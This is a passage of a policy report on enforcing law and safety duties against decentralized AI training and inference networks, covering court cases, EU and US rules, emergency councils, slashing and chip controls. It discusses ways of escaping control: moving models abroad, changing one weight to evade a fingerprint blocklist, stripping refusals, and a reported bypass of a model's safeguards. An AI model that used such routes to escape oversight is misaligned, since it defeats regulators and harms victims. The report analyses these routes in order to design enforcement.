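A court let Pertsev leave prison while he prepared his appeal, according to Cointelegraph's *Tornado Cash dev gets Dutch court nod to leave prison amid appeal*. At a preliminary hearing, his lawyers asked for information about the tracing software behind the prosecution's evidence, according to L0la L33tz's *Pertsev Appeal*. The court does not seem to have ruled on the appeal yet.

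Roman Storm, another founder, went on trial in New York in July 2025. On August 6 the jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors could not agree on the charges of conspiring to launder money and to break sanctions, so prosecutors could retry him on them. In September 2025 he asked the judge to overturn the conviction. The end of the sanctions did not settle either man's case, because neither the appeals ruling nor the delisting bears directly on the criminal charges (Greenbacker, Hutchison and colleagues, *A Whirlwind of Change*, 2025).

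Hu and Rong correctly conclude from these events that punishment had no effect on the running code. The pools processed withdrawals as usual on the day Pertsev was sentenced. But Hu and Rong go too far in saying that deterrence failed, because sanctions deterred most users and prosecutions may deter future developers. Axios expected the verdict to make programmers reluctant to work on privacy tools, and industry lawyers complain of the same effect.

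### Should developers answer for what others do?

People who publish open code argue that they cannot supervise strangers who use it. A programmer who releases a free tool may never learn who downloaded it, cannot take it back, and would face the same punishment whether 1% or 90% of its users were criminals. The DeFi Education Fund, which campaigns for developers of blockchain software, quotes a company lawyer, André Omietanski, who warns that founders will avoid the Netherlands and the rest of the EU. If they did, the code would still be published, but European authorities would have fewer people to act against.

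US courts have partly accepted this argument. In 2023 Judge Katherine Polk Failla dismissed a suit against the developers of the exchange Uniswap by people who had bought scam tokens on it. She found it illogical to hold developers liable under securities law for what unknown sellers did with their trading program, and an appeals court upheld that part of her ruling in 2025. Failla also refused to dismiss the charges against Storm and presided over his trial. The two cases involved different laws, and prosecutors alleged that Storm ran a business, knew about the stolen money and profited from it.

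The same distinction would matter for AI. Someone who publishes a general model and has no further involvement has a strong case for protection. The man who trained a model on 30 photographs of a former colleague has almost no case, because the model has only one use. A developer who also runs the gateway, collects fees and receives complaints has more control and knowledge, and therefore less excuse for not acting.

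Governments have recently given developers some protection, most of it narrow:

- In April 2025 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to pursue mixers and similar services for what their customers do. In August 2025, two weeks after Storm's conviction, a senior official added that the department would not approve certain new licensing charges over truly decentralized software whose developers do not control users' money. A later administration can reverse both policies.
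- The GENIUS Act, a US law signed in July 2025, regulates dollar-backed tokens. Its definition of the service providers it covers leaves out people who develop blockchain protocols or validate transactions.
- In July 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the CLARITY Act, which would keep developers from counting as money transmitters if they do not control customers' money. The House vote alone changed nothing for developers, and the bill went on to the Senate.
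- From December 9, 2026, new EU rules make the producers of defective software, including AI, pay for certain kinds of harm. They exempt free, open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business. A company that builds the software into a product it sells can still be liable.

The American measures are about money, so they would do little to protect someone accused of helping others make malware or abusive images. The EU exemption is more relevant to AI models, but a node operator or subnet owner who earns tokens from a model would have trouble claiming to act outside a business.

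### Suing the people who vote

If an authority cannot find a company behind a network, it may still find people who voted on how to run it. In most places, people who run a business together for profit without registering a company may legally be partners, even unintentionally. Each partner can owe the group's entire debt. If customers won $10 million from such a group, a partner with 0.1% of the tokens could owe all of it, rather than a proportional $10,000.

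Three California cases tested this idea on DAOs. Two concern the same organization, which ran a trading service called bZx and later renamed itself Ooki.

| Case | What the court decided | Stage | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFTC v. Ooki DAO, 2022–2023 | A regulator could sue the DAO as an association of its members, and the DAO had run an illegal trading platform | Default judgment, since nobody appeared to defend the DAO | A $643,542 penalty, trading bans and an order to close the website |
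| Sarcuni v. bZx DAO, 2023 | The DAO could be a partnership, and investors who held its voting tokens could be partners | Early ruling that let the case continue | No payment ordered |
| Samuels v. Lido DAO, 2024 | The DAO could be a partnership, and three of four investment firms could be partners | Early ruling that let the case continue | No payment ordered |

The Ooki case began when the founders of bZx gave control of the service to token holders in 2021. One founder had told the community that this would protect the service from regulators. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which polices US derivatives markets, fined the founders and their company $250,000 and sued the token holders' DAO the same day. It delivered the lawsuit through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post on its discussion forum. Judge William Orrick accepted this but also required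 the CFTC to serve the two founders as token holders.

Serving the lawsuit through a chat box closed the accountability gap, at least on paper, but not the incapacitation gap. The June 2023 judgment against Ooki DAO could close a website, but the trading programs could stay on the blockchain whether or not anyone obeyed it. There also seems to be no public record that anyone paid the penalty. The judgment is a weak precedent because it was entered by default, with no one arguing the other side.

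In the bZx case, customers lost money in a $55 million theft in 2021, after a hacker tricked one of the developers. They argued that everyone who held voting tokens shared the blame for poor security. In the Lido case, a man who lost money on tokens of Lido, a large Ethereum staking service, sued the DAO and four of its investors. Judge Vince Chhabria let the claims against Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly proceed because the plaintiff alleged that they helped run Lido. He dropped the claim against a fourth firm, Robot Ventures, because the complaint lacked such details about it. Both judges had to assume that the facts in the complaints were true, so neither decided that any investor was a partner.

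On this reasoning, large investors who help run a Bittensor subnet could be partners of its owner. If the subnet knowingly served a model that made sexual images of real women, a victim who could not find the subnet's anonymous owner might sue a wealthy investor instead. Investors who feared such a lawsuit might press the owner to remove the model.

The same threat could drive away the voters that a network needs to pass a safety rule. When the CFTC fined Ooki's founders, it counted token holders as members of the group if they had voted. Commissioner Summer Mersinger objected that this would punish people for taking part, even if they had voted to obey the law. Under the CFTC's definition, a holder who voted to ban a malware model could be easier to sue than one who never voted.

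Since 2024, Wyoming has let a DAO with at least 100 members register as a type of nonprofit association that can sign contracts and be sued. Its members are not liable for its debts. Uniswap's token holders voted to set one up in 2025. Registration gives courts a legal entity to address without discouraging token holders from voting, but people who build a network to avoid courts have no reason to register it.

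### Who could receive an order in an AI network

Most current AI networks have several people or companies that a court could find. The table covers a hypothetical case in which a court wants to stop a model that writes malware.

| Party | What it could do if ordered | Why the model might survive |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation behind the network | Publish new software, or stop the chain if it runs the block validators | Nodes work off the chain, and the foundation may dissolve |
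| The company behind the gateway | Remove the model, suspend accounts and keep records | Another gateway can list the model |
| The subnet owner | Rewrite the scoring so the model earns nothing | The owner may be anonymous, and scoring validators may keep the old software |
| Administrator key holders | Install new software that ends payments to the subnet | Enough of them have to sign, and customers can pay the nodes another way |
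| Large validators | Give the model a score of zero, or leave its transactions out of blocks | Only a large enough share of them can block it |
| Node owners and cloud companies | Switch off the machines | Other machines can take over |
| Websites that store the weights | Delete the files | People have already downloaded them |
| Exchanges | Freeze accounts, hand over customers' names or stop trading the token | None of this touches the model |
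| The model's developers | Take down the official copy and stop improving it | They cannot recall copies |

An order to the gateway company does the least damage to other people, because it can remove one model and leave the rest running. An American court would have little trouble reaching Chutes, which is incorporated in Delaware.

Exchanges can help hold node owners accountable, though they cannot stop a model. A node owner who earns tokens eventually wants to spend them, and most large exchanges ask customers for identification. If payments to a malware model's hosts end up at an exchange, investigators can trace them on the public chain and ask the exchange who owns the account.

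Courts are more comfortable ordering people to stop something than to build something. A removal that needs new software raises the question of who must write it. In 2016 the FBI got a court order requiring Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple resisted, and the FBI dropped the request after finding another way in, so the courts never settled the question. In England, Tulip Trading argued that Bitcoin's developers had to write code to restore its access to about 111,000 bitcoin. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2023 that the claim deserved a trial, but the company dropped the claim the next year after its founder, Craig Wright, lost a related case. By contrast, the signers in the Oasis case already had the power they needed.

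A person who cannot obey a US court order usually has a defense against punishment for disobeying it. The defense normally fails if the person made obeying impossible in order to escape the order. A founder therefore risks jail for destroying a key after a judge orders its use, but probably not for having destroyed it years earlier, as Tornado Cash's developers did.

Courts also have less power over people abroad. A US court can punish a disobedient company in Delaware, but it needs foreign help to act against a node owner in another country, and that help can take months and may never come. The court's chance of success therefore depends heavily on how many people it must reach. Suppose it has a 60% chance of reaching any given person. If it needs only two of three key holders, its chance of success is 65%, using the formula for stolen keys. If it must reach all ten hosts of a model, the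 chance is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

China's ban on Bitcoin mining shows how quickly operators can move their machines. In 2021 China had the world's largest share of mining and full authority over the miners inside its borders. Bitcoin's computing power fell by about half between May and July as miners shut down or shipped their machines abroad, then recovered by the end of the year. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that by January 2022 about a fifth of all mining was in China again, presumably in secret.

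An AI model is easier to move abroad than a warehouse of mining machines, since only a file has to cross the border. An owner who wants to keep selling malware could rent GPUs in a country that ignores foreign orders and resume the same day. The gateway and the exchanges would be harder to replace, because customers have to find the gateway and trust the exchanges.

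## Meeting the duties set by AI law

Most duties in AI law apply to anyone who fits a definition, such as the "provider" of a model, whereas a court order is directed at a particular person. Whoever fits the definition must perform the duties on time, without waiting for an order. In a permissionless network, it can be hard to tell who that is, and that person may be unable to carry out the duties.

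### Who counts as the provider

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It has separate rules for models and for systems, which are products built around a model, such as a chatbot or an image generator. The provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has others develop it, and offers it in the EU under their own name. This applies whether or not they charge for the model, and wherever they are based.

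When many parties train a model together, the coordinator is usually the provider, although the group itself might be, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission enforces the Act's rules for these models and bases its decisions on the guidelines.

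Covenant AI is almost certainly the provider of Covenant-72B, because it chose the data, managed the run and published the model under its own name. The 70 or more node owners are not providers. Hugging Face is not one either, because the Commission treats the developer who uploads a model as its provider, not the website.

The answer is less clear for the kind of network that Long describes, in which participants own shares of a model and customers can use it only through the network. Selling access through a programming interface counts as offering the model in the EU, so some party would have to follow the rules. The coordinator might be the account that created the run or the developers of the coordinating program. If neither fits, the group might be the provider, and a group of anonymous node owners has no employee to write its documents or answer the Commission's letters. A regulator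 might then look for individual members to pursue, as plaintiffs in California have done with DAOs.

A developer outside the EU can also decline the role of provider. If it clearly rules out use of its model in the EU and another company sells a product containing the model there anyway, the European Commission treats that company as the provider. A license term could therefore move the duties from the organizer of a training run to a gateway. Covenant AI's license has no such term and lets anyone use the model anywhere.

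People who fine-tune a model rarely become its provider. The Commission treats them as providers only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rule of thumb is that this takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Covenant-72B, that would mean training on about 370 billion more tokens, while Covenant AI's own fine-tuning used 14.8 billion.

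This rule of thumb works better for changes to a model's abilities than for changes to its safety. Removing a model's refusals, as somebody had done to the copy an intruder installed at Prime Intellect, usually takes very little computing, so whoever does it would seldom reach the threshold.

### Two size thresholds

The duties also depend on how much computing went into training a model. The Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a "systemic risk". Its provider must also test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

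Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, so the usual estimate is

6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³

Lidin and colleagues' figures support the token count. They report about 1.09 trillion tokens in the main phase and 14.2 billion in a final phase on better data, for a total of 1.104 trillion. Fine-tuning added another 1.3%. It is less clear whether to include work the network discarded. Counting every update that nodes submitted, not only those the validator used, would raise the compute total to about 6.9 × 10²³.

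With either figure, the model falls between the thresholds. The smaller figure is nearly five times the lower threshold, and the larger is about a fifteenth of the upper one. Covenant AI would have had to train the same model on about 23 trillion tokens to reach the upper threshold of 10²⁵.

By the same estimate, INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B fall below 10²³, and Psyche's Consilience is above it. But a model over the threshold does not count as general-purpose if it can't competently perform a wide range of tasks. Nous could try that argument for the Consilience checkpoint that Lidin and colleagues tested, which answered 24.2% of MMLU questions correctly, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four answers.

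### Paperwork for an open model

Every provider of a general-purpose model must adopt a policy for obeying EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. It must also keep technical documents for regulators, inform companies that build on the model and, if it is outside the EU, appoint a representative there.

Providers of open-source models without systemic risk have to provide only the copyright policy and the data summary. To qualify, they have to publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. Their license has to let anyone use, change and share the model, and they may not make money from it.

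Covenant AI seems to meet these conditions, although there is some doubt about the last one. It gave the model away, but the subnet earned tokens during training. Those tokens came from the blockchain rather than from the model's users, so the exemption probably still applies. A model that nobody can download, like the one Long proposes, could not qualify.

Covenant AI could write both remaining documents without help from the nodes, because its team chose the data. The main training phase used web text from DCLM, a public collection. The final phase mixed about 27% instructions, 20% synthetic web pages, 15% code, 13% math and 25% ordinary web text. The scoring system makes the summary more reliable, since nodes that didn't train on their assigned data would tend to score badly. In a Psyche run whose participants kept their data private, perhaps nobody could write a complete summary or check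 whether copyright owners had opted out.

Covenant-72B came out in March 2026, so these duties applied from its release. Providers of models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

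The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The changes postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, by 12 to 16 months but rolled back nothing already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent website about the Act. The duties for models therefore still apply.

### Incidents and recalls

The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Providers that sign a voluntary 2025 code of practice have two days to report their model's part in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other serious harm.

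No model trained over the internet has come close to 10²⁵ calculations, so this duty has not applied to any of them. The Commission can also designate a smaller model if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, but Covenant-72B performs about as well as a Meta model from 2023.

Inference networks have a different problem, because they mostly run models that other companies trained. Suppose a company publishes an open model that took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, and a Chutes customer uses it to attack a power grid. The company, as the model's provider, would have to report the model's part in the attack, but it cannot see what happens on other people's machines. Chutes might hear about the attack first, from the police or an abuse report, but the reporting duty doesn't apply to a service that hosts the model.

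Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. The 2026 amendments did not change this power. Covenant AI could delete its official copies from Hugging Face in minutes, but it could not recall anyone else's copies. The request would go to Covenant AI, so a gateway that hosted the model could keep hosting it until some other authority contacted the gateway.

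The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave the AI Office new powers over certain AI systems. The office can demand access to a system, order a company to keep records, inspect premises in the EU and impose daily penalties. The woman in the Chutes example needs an order to keep records before the company deletes the IP addresses. But these powers cover only systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and systems in very large online platforms and search engines. The man who made pictures of her used somebody else's image model, so her complaint would probably go to a national regulator.

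The daily penalties can reach 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover. For a company with €10 million in annual turnover, that is at most about €1,370 a day. An unregistered group of node owners may have no accounts to calculate that percentage from.

### The ban on "nudification" systems

One rule in the amendments applies directly to what people do on inference networks. Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban also covers systems that make child sexual abuse material.

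Offering a system in the EU breaks the ban if the system's purpose is to make such material, or if it predictably makes such material without "significant technical modification" and lacks reasonable safeguards. Using a system breaks the ban only if the user intends to make such material, and the Act does not cover people who use AI for purely private purposes.

The man who used Chutes to deploy a model of his former colleague would probably break the ban if Europeans could buy pictures from it, since the model has no other purpose. An open-source license would not protect him, because the Act's open-source exemption does not cover banned practices.

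Chutes' position is less clear, because it neither built the model nor chose to offer it. According to the preamble of the European Union's amending law, providers with "effective control" over a system, for example through a website, may have to follow up on reports of misuse. If a regulator treated Chutes as the provider of every model its customers deploy, removing this one two days after a complaint would not be enough. Chutes would need safeguards beforehand, such as testing each User Chute before signing it. Node owners are probably safe, because they cannot see the pictures and do not decide what the model is for.

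Regulators will also have to decide what the ban means for the developer of the general image model the man started from. If training a small add-on on a home computer is a significant technical modification, only the add-on's maker breaks the ban. If it isn't, the developer needs safeguards that survive fine-tuning, but nobody knows how to reliably build those into open weights. The preamble allows regulators to take an open-source release into account when they judge which corrective measures are reasonable, so they will probably pursue add-ons and services first.

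December 2 was also the deadline for older image, audio, video and text generators to start marking their output as artificial in a machine-readable form. Chutes could build these marks into the software it signs, which would prevent nodes from leaving them out. On Akash, customers bring their own software, so each customer would have to add the marks.

### American removal and reporting laws

The Take It Down Act, a US law from May 2025, covers sexual images posted without the consent of the person they show, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, websites have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make a reasonable effort to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement.

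The 48-hour rule covers websites and apps that mainly give users a forum for their own content. That fits Civitai, where people post pictures, much better than Chutes, which sends each picture to the customer who asked for it. The rule covers images but not the models that make them, so the woman could get pictures of herself taken off a forum within two days, but the Act gives her no right to have the model taken off Chutes or Hugging Face. For that, she would have to rely on the platforms' own terms. Prosecutors could charge the man if he knowingly published the pictures, an offense that carries up to two years in prison when the victim is an adult.

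A network that ran a public picture forum would fall under the 48-hour rule. A vote like Compound's would miss that deadline by days, and Bittensor's planned procedure could miss it too. A network using either procedure would need someone who could delete a picture without a vote.

California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to report safety incidents. Under California's law, in force since January 2026, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours.

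Both laws apply only to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, about 210 times the estimate for Covenant-72B. New York's law also covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and California can impose its civil penalties only on companies of that size. Neither law covers any decentralized network today. A network that trained a model above the threshold could probably meet the deadlines for reporting incidents, since one informed person can send a report. But the deadlines run from when the developer discovers the incident, and a developer that keeps no request logs may never discover one.

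In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress does not seem to have overridden either of these laws.

### Who could meet each deadline

The table shows what three kinds of network could do if each duty applied to them. The entries are inferences from the networks' powers.

| Duty | Deadline | Company-run gateway, such as Chutes | Foundation-run chain, such as Bittensor | Network without a controlling party |
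|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize the training data (EU) | On release | Yes, for models it trained | Only the team behind the training run could | Nobody, if nodes use private data |
| Keep sexual-image systems off the market (EU) | Before launch | Yes, by testing models before signing them | No, but its signers could end payments | Each host, for its own machine |
| Remove a sexual image (US) | 48 hours | Yes | No, because the image is not on the chain | Each host, for its own copy |
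| Report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days (EU code), 15 days (California), 72 hours (New York) | Yes, if it finds out | Yes, if somebody tells the foundation | Anyone could, but nobody may know that they have to |
| Withdraw a model (EU) | When the Commission asks | Yes, from its own service | It could stop paying the hosts | No |
| Cut off foreign users (US) | Immediately | Yes, by cutting off everyone | It could halt the chain, but the nodes would keep running | No |

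The foundation is poorly placed to meet these duties. Its signers control the chain's money and rules, but most of the duties concern files, pictures and customers, which are not on the chain.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

The duty to cut off foreign users comes from a US government order to one company, Anthropic, which received it on June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government used its power over exports to bar all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two of the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

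Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for all customers, so it decided to comply in less than seven hours. Its other models stayed available. The government had not asked it to cut off Americans, but the company presumably had no quick way to tell which customers were foreign. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI companies to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality.

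*Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the government cited national security. Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details, and that it understood the concern to be a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic complied but argued that the government should block models only through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The government later lifted the restrictions, ending a weeks-long dispute, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*.

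Anthropic could act this fast because it had never published the weights, and its speed did not depend on whether the government's reasons were sound.

The order required nothing of decentralized AI projects, because none of them had the weights of either model. But it gave them a good argument for their approach, since a government cannot take back an open model from people who already have the file. The same fact is an argument against that approach for anyone who wants a dangerous model withdrawn quickly.

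The government would have more trouble enforcing a similar order against a model that runs on a network. If the weights were secret, a gateway company in the United States could stop serving the model the same evening. But the order would also cover node owners, who hold copies of the weights, and somebody would have to find out which of them were foreign. If the weights were already public, the government might not have the power to issue the order, because US export rules generally don't cover publicly available information.

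Covenant AI could not have compiled a list of participants' nationalities from Bittensor's records. The records identify the 70 or more participants in its run only by numbered slots on the chain. Slots can change owners, so the records do not even show how many people took part.

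## Proposals for limited enforcement powers

A network can prepare for a dangerous model without giving three people full control or waiting weeks for a vote. Several blockchains that handle money already give a small group some emergency powers, and researchers have proposed rules that would work automatically. No AI network seems to have adopted these designs for safety, so the evidence again comes mostly from thefts.

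### An elected emergency council

Arbitrum One is a blockchain that processes transactions cheaply and records them on Ethereum. Its token holders govern it as a DAO. Their votes on important changes take weeks, so they also elect a Security Council for emergencies. The council has 12 members in two groups, and nine must sign an emergency action. According to Arbitrum DAO, token holders can remove members who act against the DAO's interests. In August 2026 token holders lengthened members' terms from one year to two, so they have fewer chances to replace members at elections.

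The council may act on anything urgent and can replace the programs that Arbitrum depends on. It has done so at least four times since October 2025. The times for the two repairs below come from the council's own reports, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025) and *Security Council Emergency Action* (May 2026).

| Date | What the council did | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| October 13, 2025 | Fixed a software bug | About two hours after the Arbitrum Foundation's warning |
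| April 20, 2026 | Froze 30,766 ether, worth $71 million | Two days after the theft |
| May 24, 2026 | Fixed a flaw in the program that delays the DAO's decisions | 66 hours after the Foundation's warning |
| October 30, 2026 | Froze 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB (Arbitrum's token), worth about $30 million in all | About a day after the theft |

The April freeze followed a $292 million theft from Kelp DAO, a service for people who stake ether, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). The council's report on the freeze, also titled *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), explains how it moved the ether without the thief's key. Members changed the program that carries messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum so that it would accept a message as though the thief had sent it. The message moved the ether to an address from which only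 the DAO can release it. Members then restored the original program. They did all of this in one transaction so that nobody else could use the altered version.

Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) describes how the council used the same method in October on part of the money stolen from Binance. Nine people could use it to move anybody else's money on Arbitrum. In comments under the April report, several token holders thanked the council and then asked when it would be allowed to do this again. One pointed out that the council had never published its criteria.

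*Security Council Members* lists documenting every action and publishing a report among members' duties. This is a modest form of review because members report on their own actions. The report on the April freeze explains in detail what the council did but does not identify who requested it.

A council with these powers could seize the earnings of people who host a malware model. It would take longer to do anything it had not done before, because someone would have to write and check the new code before nine people could sign it.

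### Keys that can only pause or cancel

ENS, the naming service, also has a security council, but it can only cancel proposals that token holders have approved and that have not yet taken effect. ENS DAO created it because voter turnout is low relative to the size of the treasury. Four of the council's eight members must sign to cancel a proposal. They are supposed to act only in situations such as a proposal that breaks the ENS constitution, or one that passes because voters had a financial reason to harm the DAO. The vote that Humpy won at Compound is the kind of case the power is meant for.

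The power also expires. Anyone could have switched it off permanently after two years and a week, starting on July 24, 2026, but token holders voted to renew it for two more years, according to ENS DAO's *Renewal of the Security Council*. The proposal included a new version of the program that lets token holders extend the power with a single vote each time. Easy renewal weakens the time limit, although the council still loses its power if nobody proposes an extension.

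Other projects have keys that can pause a service but not change it. Such a narrow power helps only in emergencies its designers anticipated. In 2021, for example, Compound's pause key could stop new deposits and loans but not withdrawals or COMP payments, so it was no help with that year's bug in COMP payments.

A narrow power can safely require fewer signatures, because a thief who steals the keys can do less with them. The table again assumes made-up chances of 5% a year that a thief gets any given key and 20% that any given signer is unreachable, all independent.

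| Arrangement | What signers can do | Thief gets enough keys in a year | Too few signers reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bittensor, 2 of 3 | Change anything | 0.7% | 10.4% |
| ENS, 4 of 8 | Cancel a proposal | 0.04% | 1.0% |
| Arbitrum, 9 of 12 | Change anything | Less than one in a billion | 20.5% |

The last figure is probably too pessimistic for Arbitrum, which expects council members to be reachable in an emergency and to take part in drills. But Arbitrum's *BoLD upgrade playbook for multisig and security council chains* says that collecting a council's signatures for a planned upgrade can take days.

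An AI network could combine these limits. For example, Bittensor could let any four of eight people from separate organizations stop new tokens from going to one subnet for 14 days. They would have to publish a reason the same day and could not pause the same subnet again without a vote. The code for pausing would already exist, so they could act within minutes of agreeing. If someone stole four of the eight keys, they could deprive one subnet of two weeks of income.

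The pause ends on day 15 unless enough token holders vote to keep it, and the network then starts paying for the malware model again. A vote like Compound's takes seven days and would finish in time, but releasing frozen money on Arbitrum takes about 49. On Arbitrum, however, the money stays frozen until token holders vote to release it. Few people vote in most DAOs, so the default outcome will often stand. A pause that lasts until a vote ends it would be safer against dangerous models, but it would also let four people cut off a harmless one indefinitely.

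Even a well-designed pause would affect only the network's own payments. The signers would also have to learn about the model first, which encrypted inference makes harder.

### Rules built into the system

Hu and Rong argue for rules that don't depend on anyone acting in time. Laws and court orders are instructions to people, so they fail if nobody can receive them or carry them out. Hu and Rong want the software that agents and networks run on to block forbidden actions, much as a barrier between two lanes of traffic works whatever the drivers intend. Regulators would then deal with the people who write the shared software and make the hardware, who are fewer and easier to find than the users.

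Their examples are two draft standards for software agents on Ethereum. ERC-8004 sets up public registers of agents' identities and reputations. Agents that are not in the registers cannot be found through them or build up a reputation there. ERC-8183 holds a customer's payment until an evaluator confirms that the job is done. Optional code can also block a job if the agent's reputation is too low. Neither standard was mature or widely used as of May 2026.

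An AI network could use a similar escrow and pay a host only after an evaluator confirmed that its model had passed a safety test. Someone would have to choose the evaluator, however, and if customers did, those who wanted malware would pick one that allowed it. Hu and Rong acknowledge that such rules bind only agents that enter the system, and that agents may move to a more permissive chain.

They also set four conditions for rules of this kind:

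- **Legitimacy:** the people who write the rules need recognized authority to do so.
- **Contestability:** others must be able to challenge and change the rules.
- **Transparency:** outsiders must be able to understand what the rules do, which takes more than publishing the code.
- **Non-domination:** no group should be able to use the rules to exercise arbitrary power over everyone else.

By their own account, no existing proposal meets all four conditions. The conditions also conflict with the main attraction of built-in rules, because somebody can switch off a rule that people can challenge and change.

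When OpenRouter disconnected Phala in November 2026, Phala lost most of its traffic, and no protocol rule was involved. Hu and Rong therefore overstate their case when they call architecture the only form of regulation that directly affects decentralized AI.

### Confiscating stake for hosting a banned model

Slashing is the built-in penalty that blockchains already use, and a network could extend it to safety. One possible version would work like this:

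1. A list keeper publishes the fingerprint of a banned model's weights.
2. Hosts get three days to stop running it.
3. After that, anyone can submit proof that a host is still running it.
4. A smart contract checks the proof and locks the host's stake.
5. If the host does not win an appeal, the contract gives part of the stake to the person who reported it and destroys the rest.

Gathering proof is the easier part of enforcement. On the Open Inference Market, for example, an investigator could buy one answer from a suspected host and submit the signed job envelope and receipt as evidence. If the host uses a trusted execution environment, its certificate could identify the model without revealing any customer's prompts.

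Let S be the host's stake, g its daily profit from the banned model and p the chance per day that somebody reports it successfully. Hosting does not pay if

p × S > g

If an operator has staked $10,000 and makes $200 a day by breaking a rule, a 2% daily chance of being caught and losing the stake is enough to offset the profit. If the service sells to the public, one competitor looking for a reward would probably make detection that likely.

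A host could change the model's fingerprint in ten minutes by altering one weight. If the host does this after every listing and the list keeper needs two days to find each new version, the model stays off the list more than 99% of the time. The network could instead ban anything that closely resembles the listed model, but then a program or a person would have to judge resemblance. A harmless model and a dangerous one may both be light fine-tunes of the same open model, with almost identical weights. Wrong judgments would cost honest hosts their stakes, and many would leave.

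A host that runs signed software inside a TEE, as on Chutes, may not know what it is running. Fair enforcement would require either warning such hosts or instead punishing whoever approved the software.

All four of Hu and Rong's conditions apply to maintaining the list. If token holders vote on it, hosts who profit from a model can vote to leave it off. If a company maintains it, it may add its rivals' models. Publishing the list in full would give people who want dangerous models a directory. Scrambling the entries, as the Bad Bits list for IPFS does, lets a host check any file it already has against the list, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether somebody has added a lawful political model. Having entries expire after a year unless the maintainer justifies them again would limit the damage from a bad listing but give the maintainer more work.

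### Controls in the chips

A rule built into AI chips could work even if everyone in a network refused to cooperate. The basic technique is attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about the software it is running, and anyone can check the signature. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) already do this. Proposed chips would also count their own calculations, or stop working unless somebody renewed their license.

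*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 hardware mechanisms. One design would put 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, using less than 1% of the transistors on an NVIDIA H100. The H100 already has counters for calculations, but they exist for debugging, and an owner could probably evade them. The paper cites an estimate that reliable counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread, so they would be in wide use some time between 2032 and 2034 if work began now.

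Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, suggests three rules to start with:

- Chips keep a signed record of any training run above a certain size.
- The most capable models run only on approved machines, so that nobody can secretly copy them.
- Chips check in with an authority from time to time, and slow down if they miss a check.

Chips without a permanent internet connection could check a license stored on the machine and renew it later. None of the rules concerns a model's purpose. For example, a chip that counts calculations would not detect someone fine-tuning an image model on 30 photographs of a colleague.

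The main gap is chips already in use, most of which will never have these features. Gomes compares the problem to the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-destroying chemicals by restricting new production while tolerating existing stocks. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a report on such chips, worry more about existing chips, because a country or company could stockpile unrestricted ones and train a banned model on them. They propose registering large stocks and accepting that some people will still get small amounts of unregistered computing power, since their concern is the most powerful models.

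That compromise leaves out nearly every network in this report. Covenant's run used less than 0.1% of the number of GPUs Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. Agora ran mostly on consumer GPUs, which Aarne and Petrie think the rules could probably exempt. Controls in chips would matter for decentralized training if it grew as large as Long hopes.

They would also concentrate power far more than Bittensor's administrator key does, because whoever set the rules could slow down chips worldwide. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival groups of countries could each build one of two security processors for every device, and the device would lock if the processors disagreed. Gomes mentions letting a quorum of states control the rules. Either arrangement needs governments to agree and a few companies, mainly NVIDIA and its manufacturer TSMC, to cooperate.

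### Blocklists that operators choose to use
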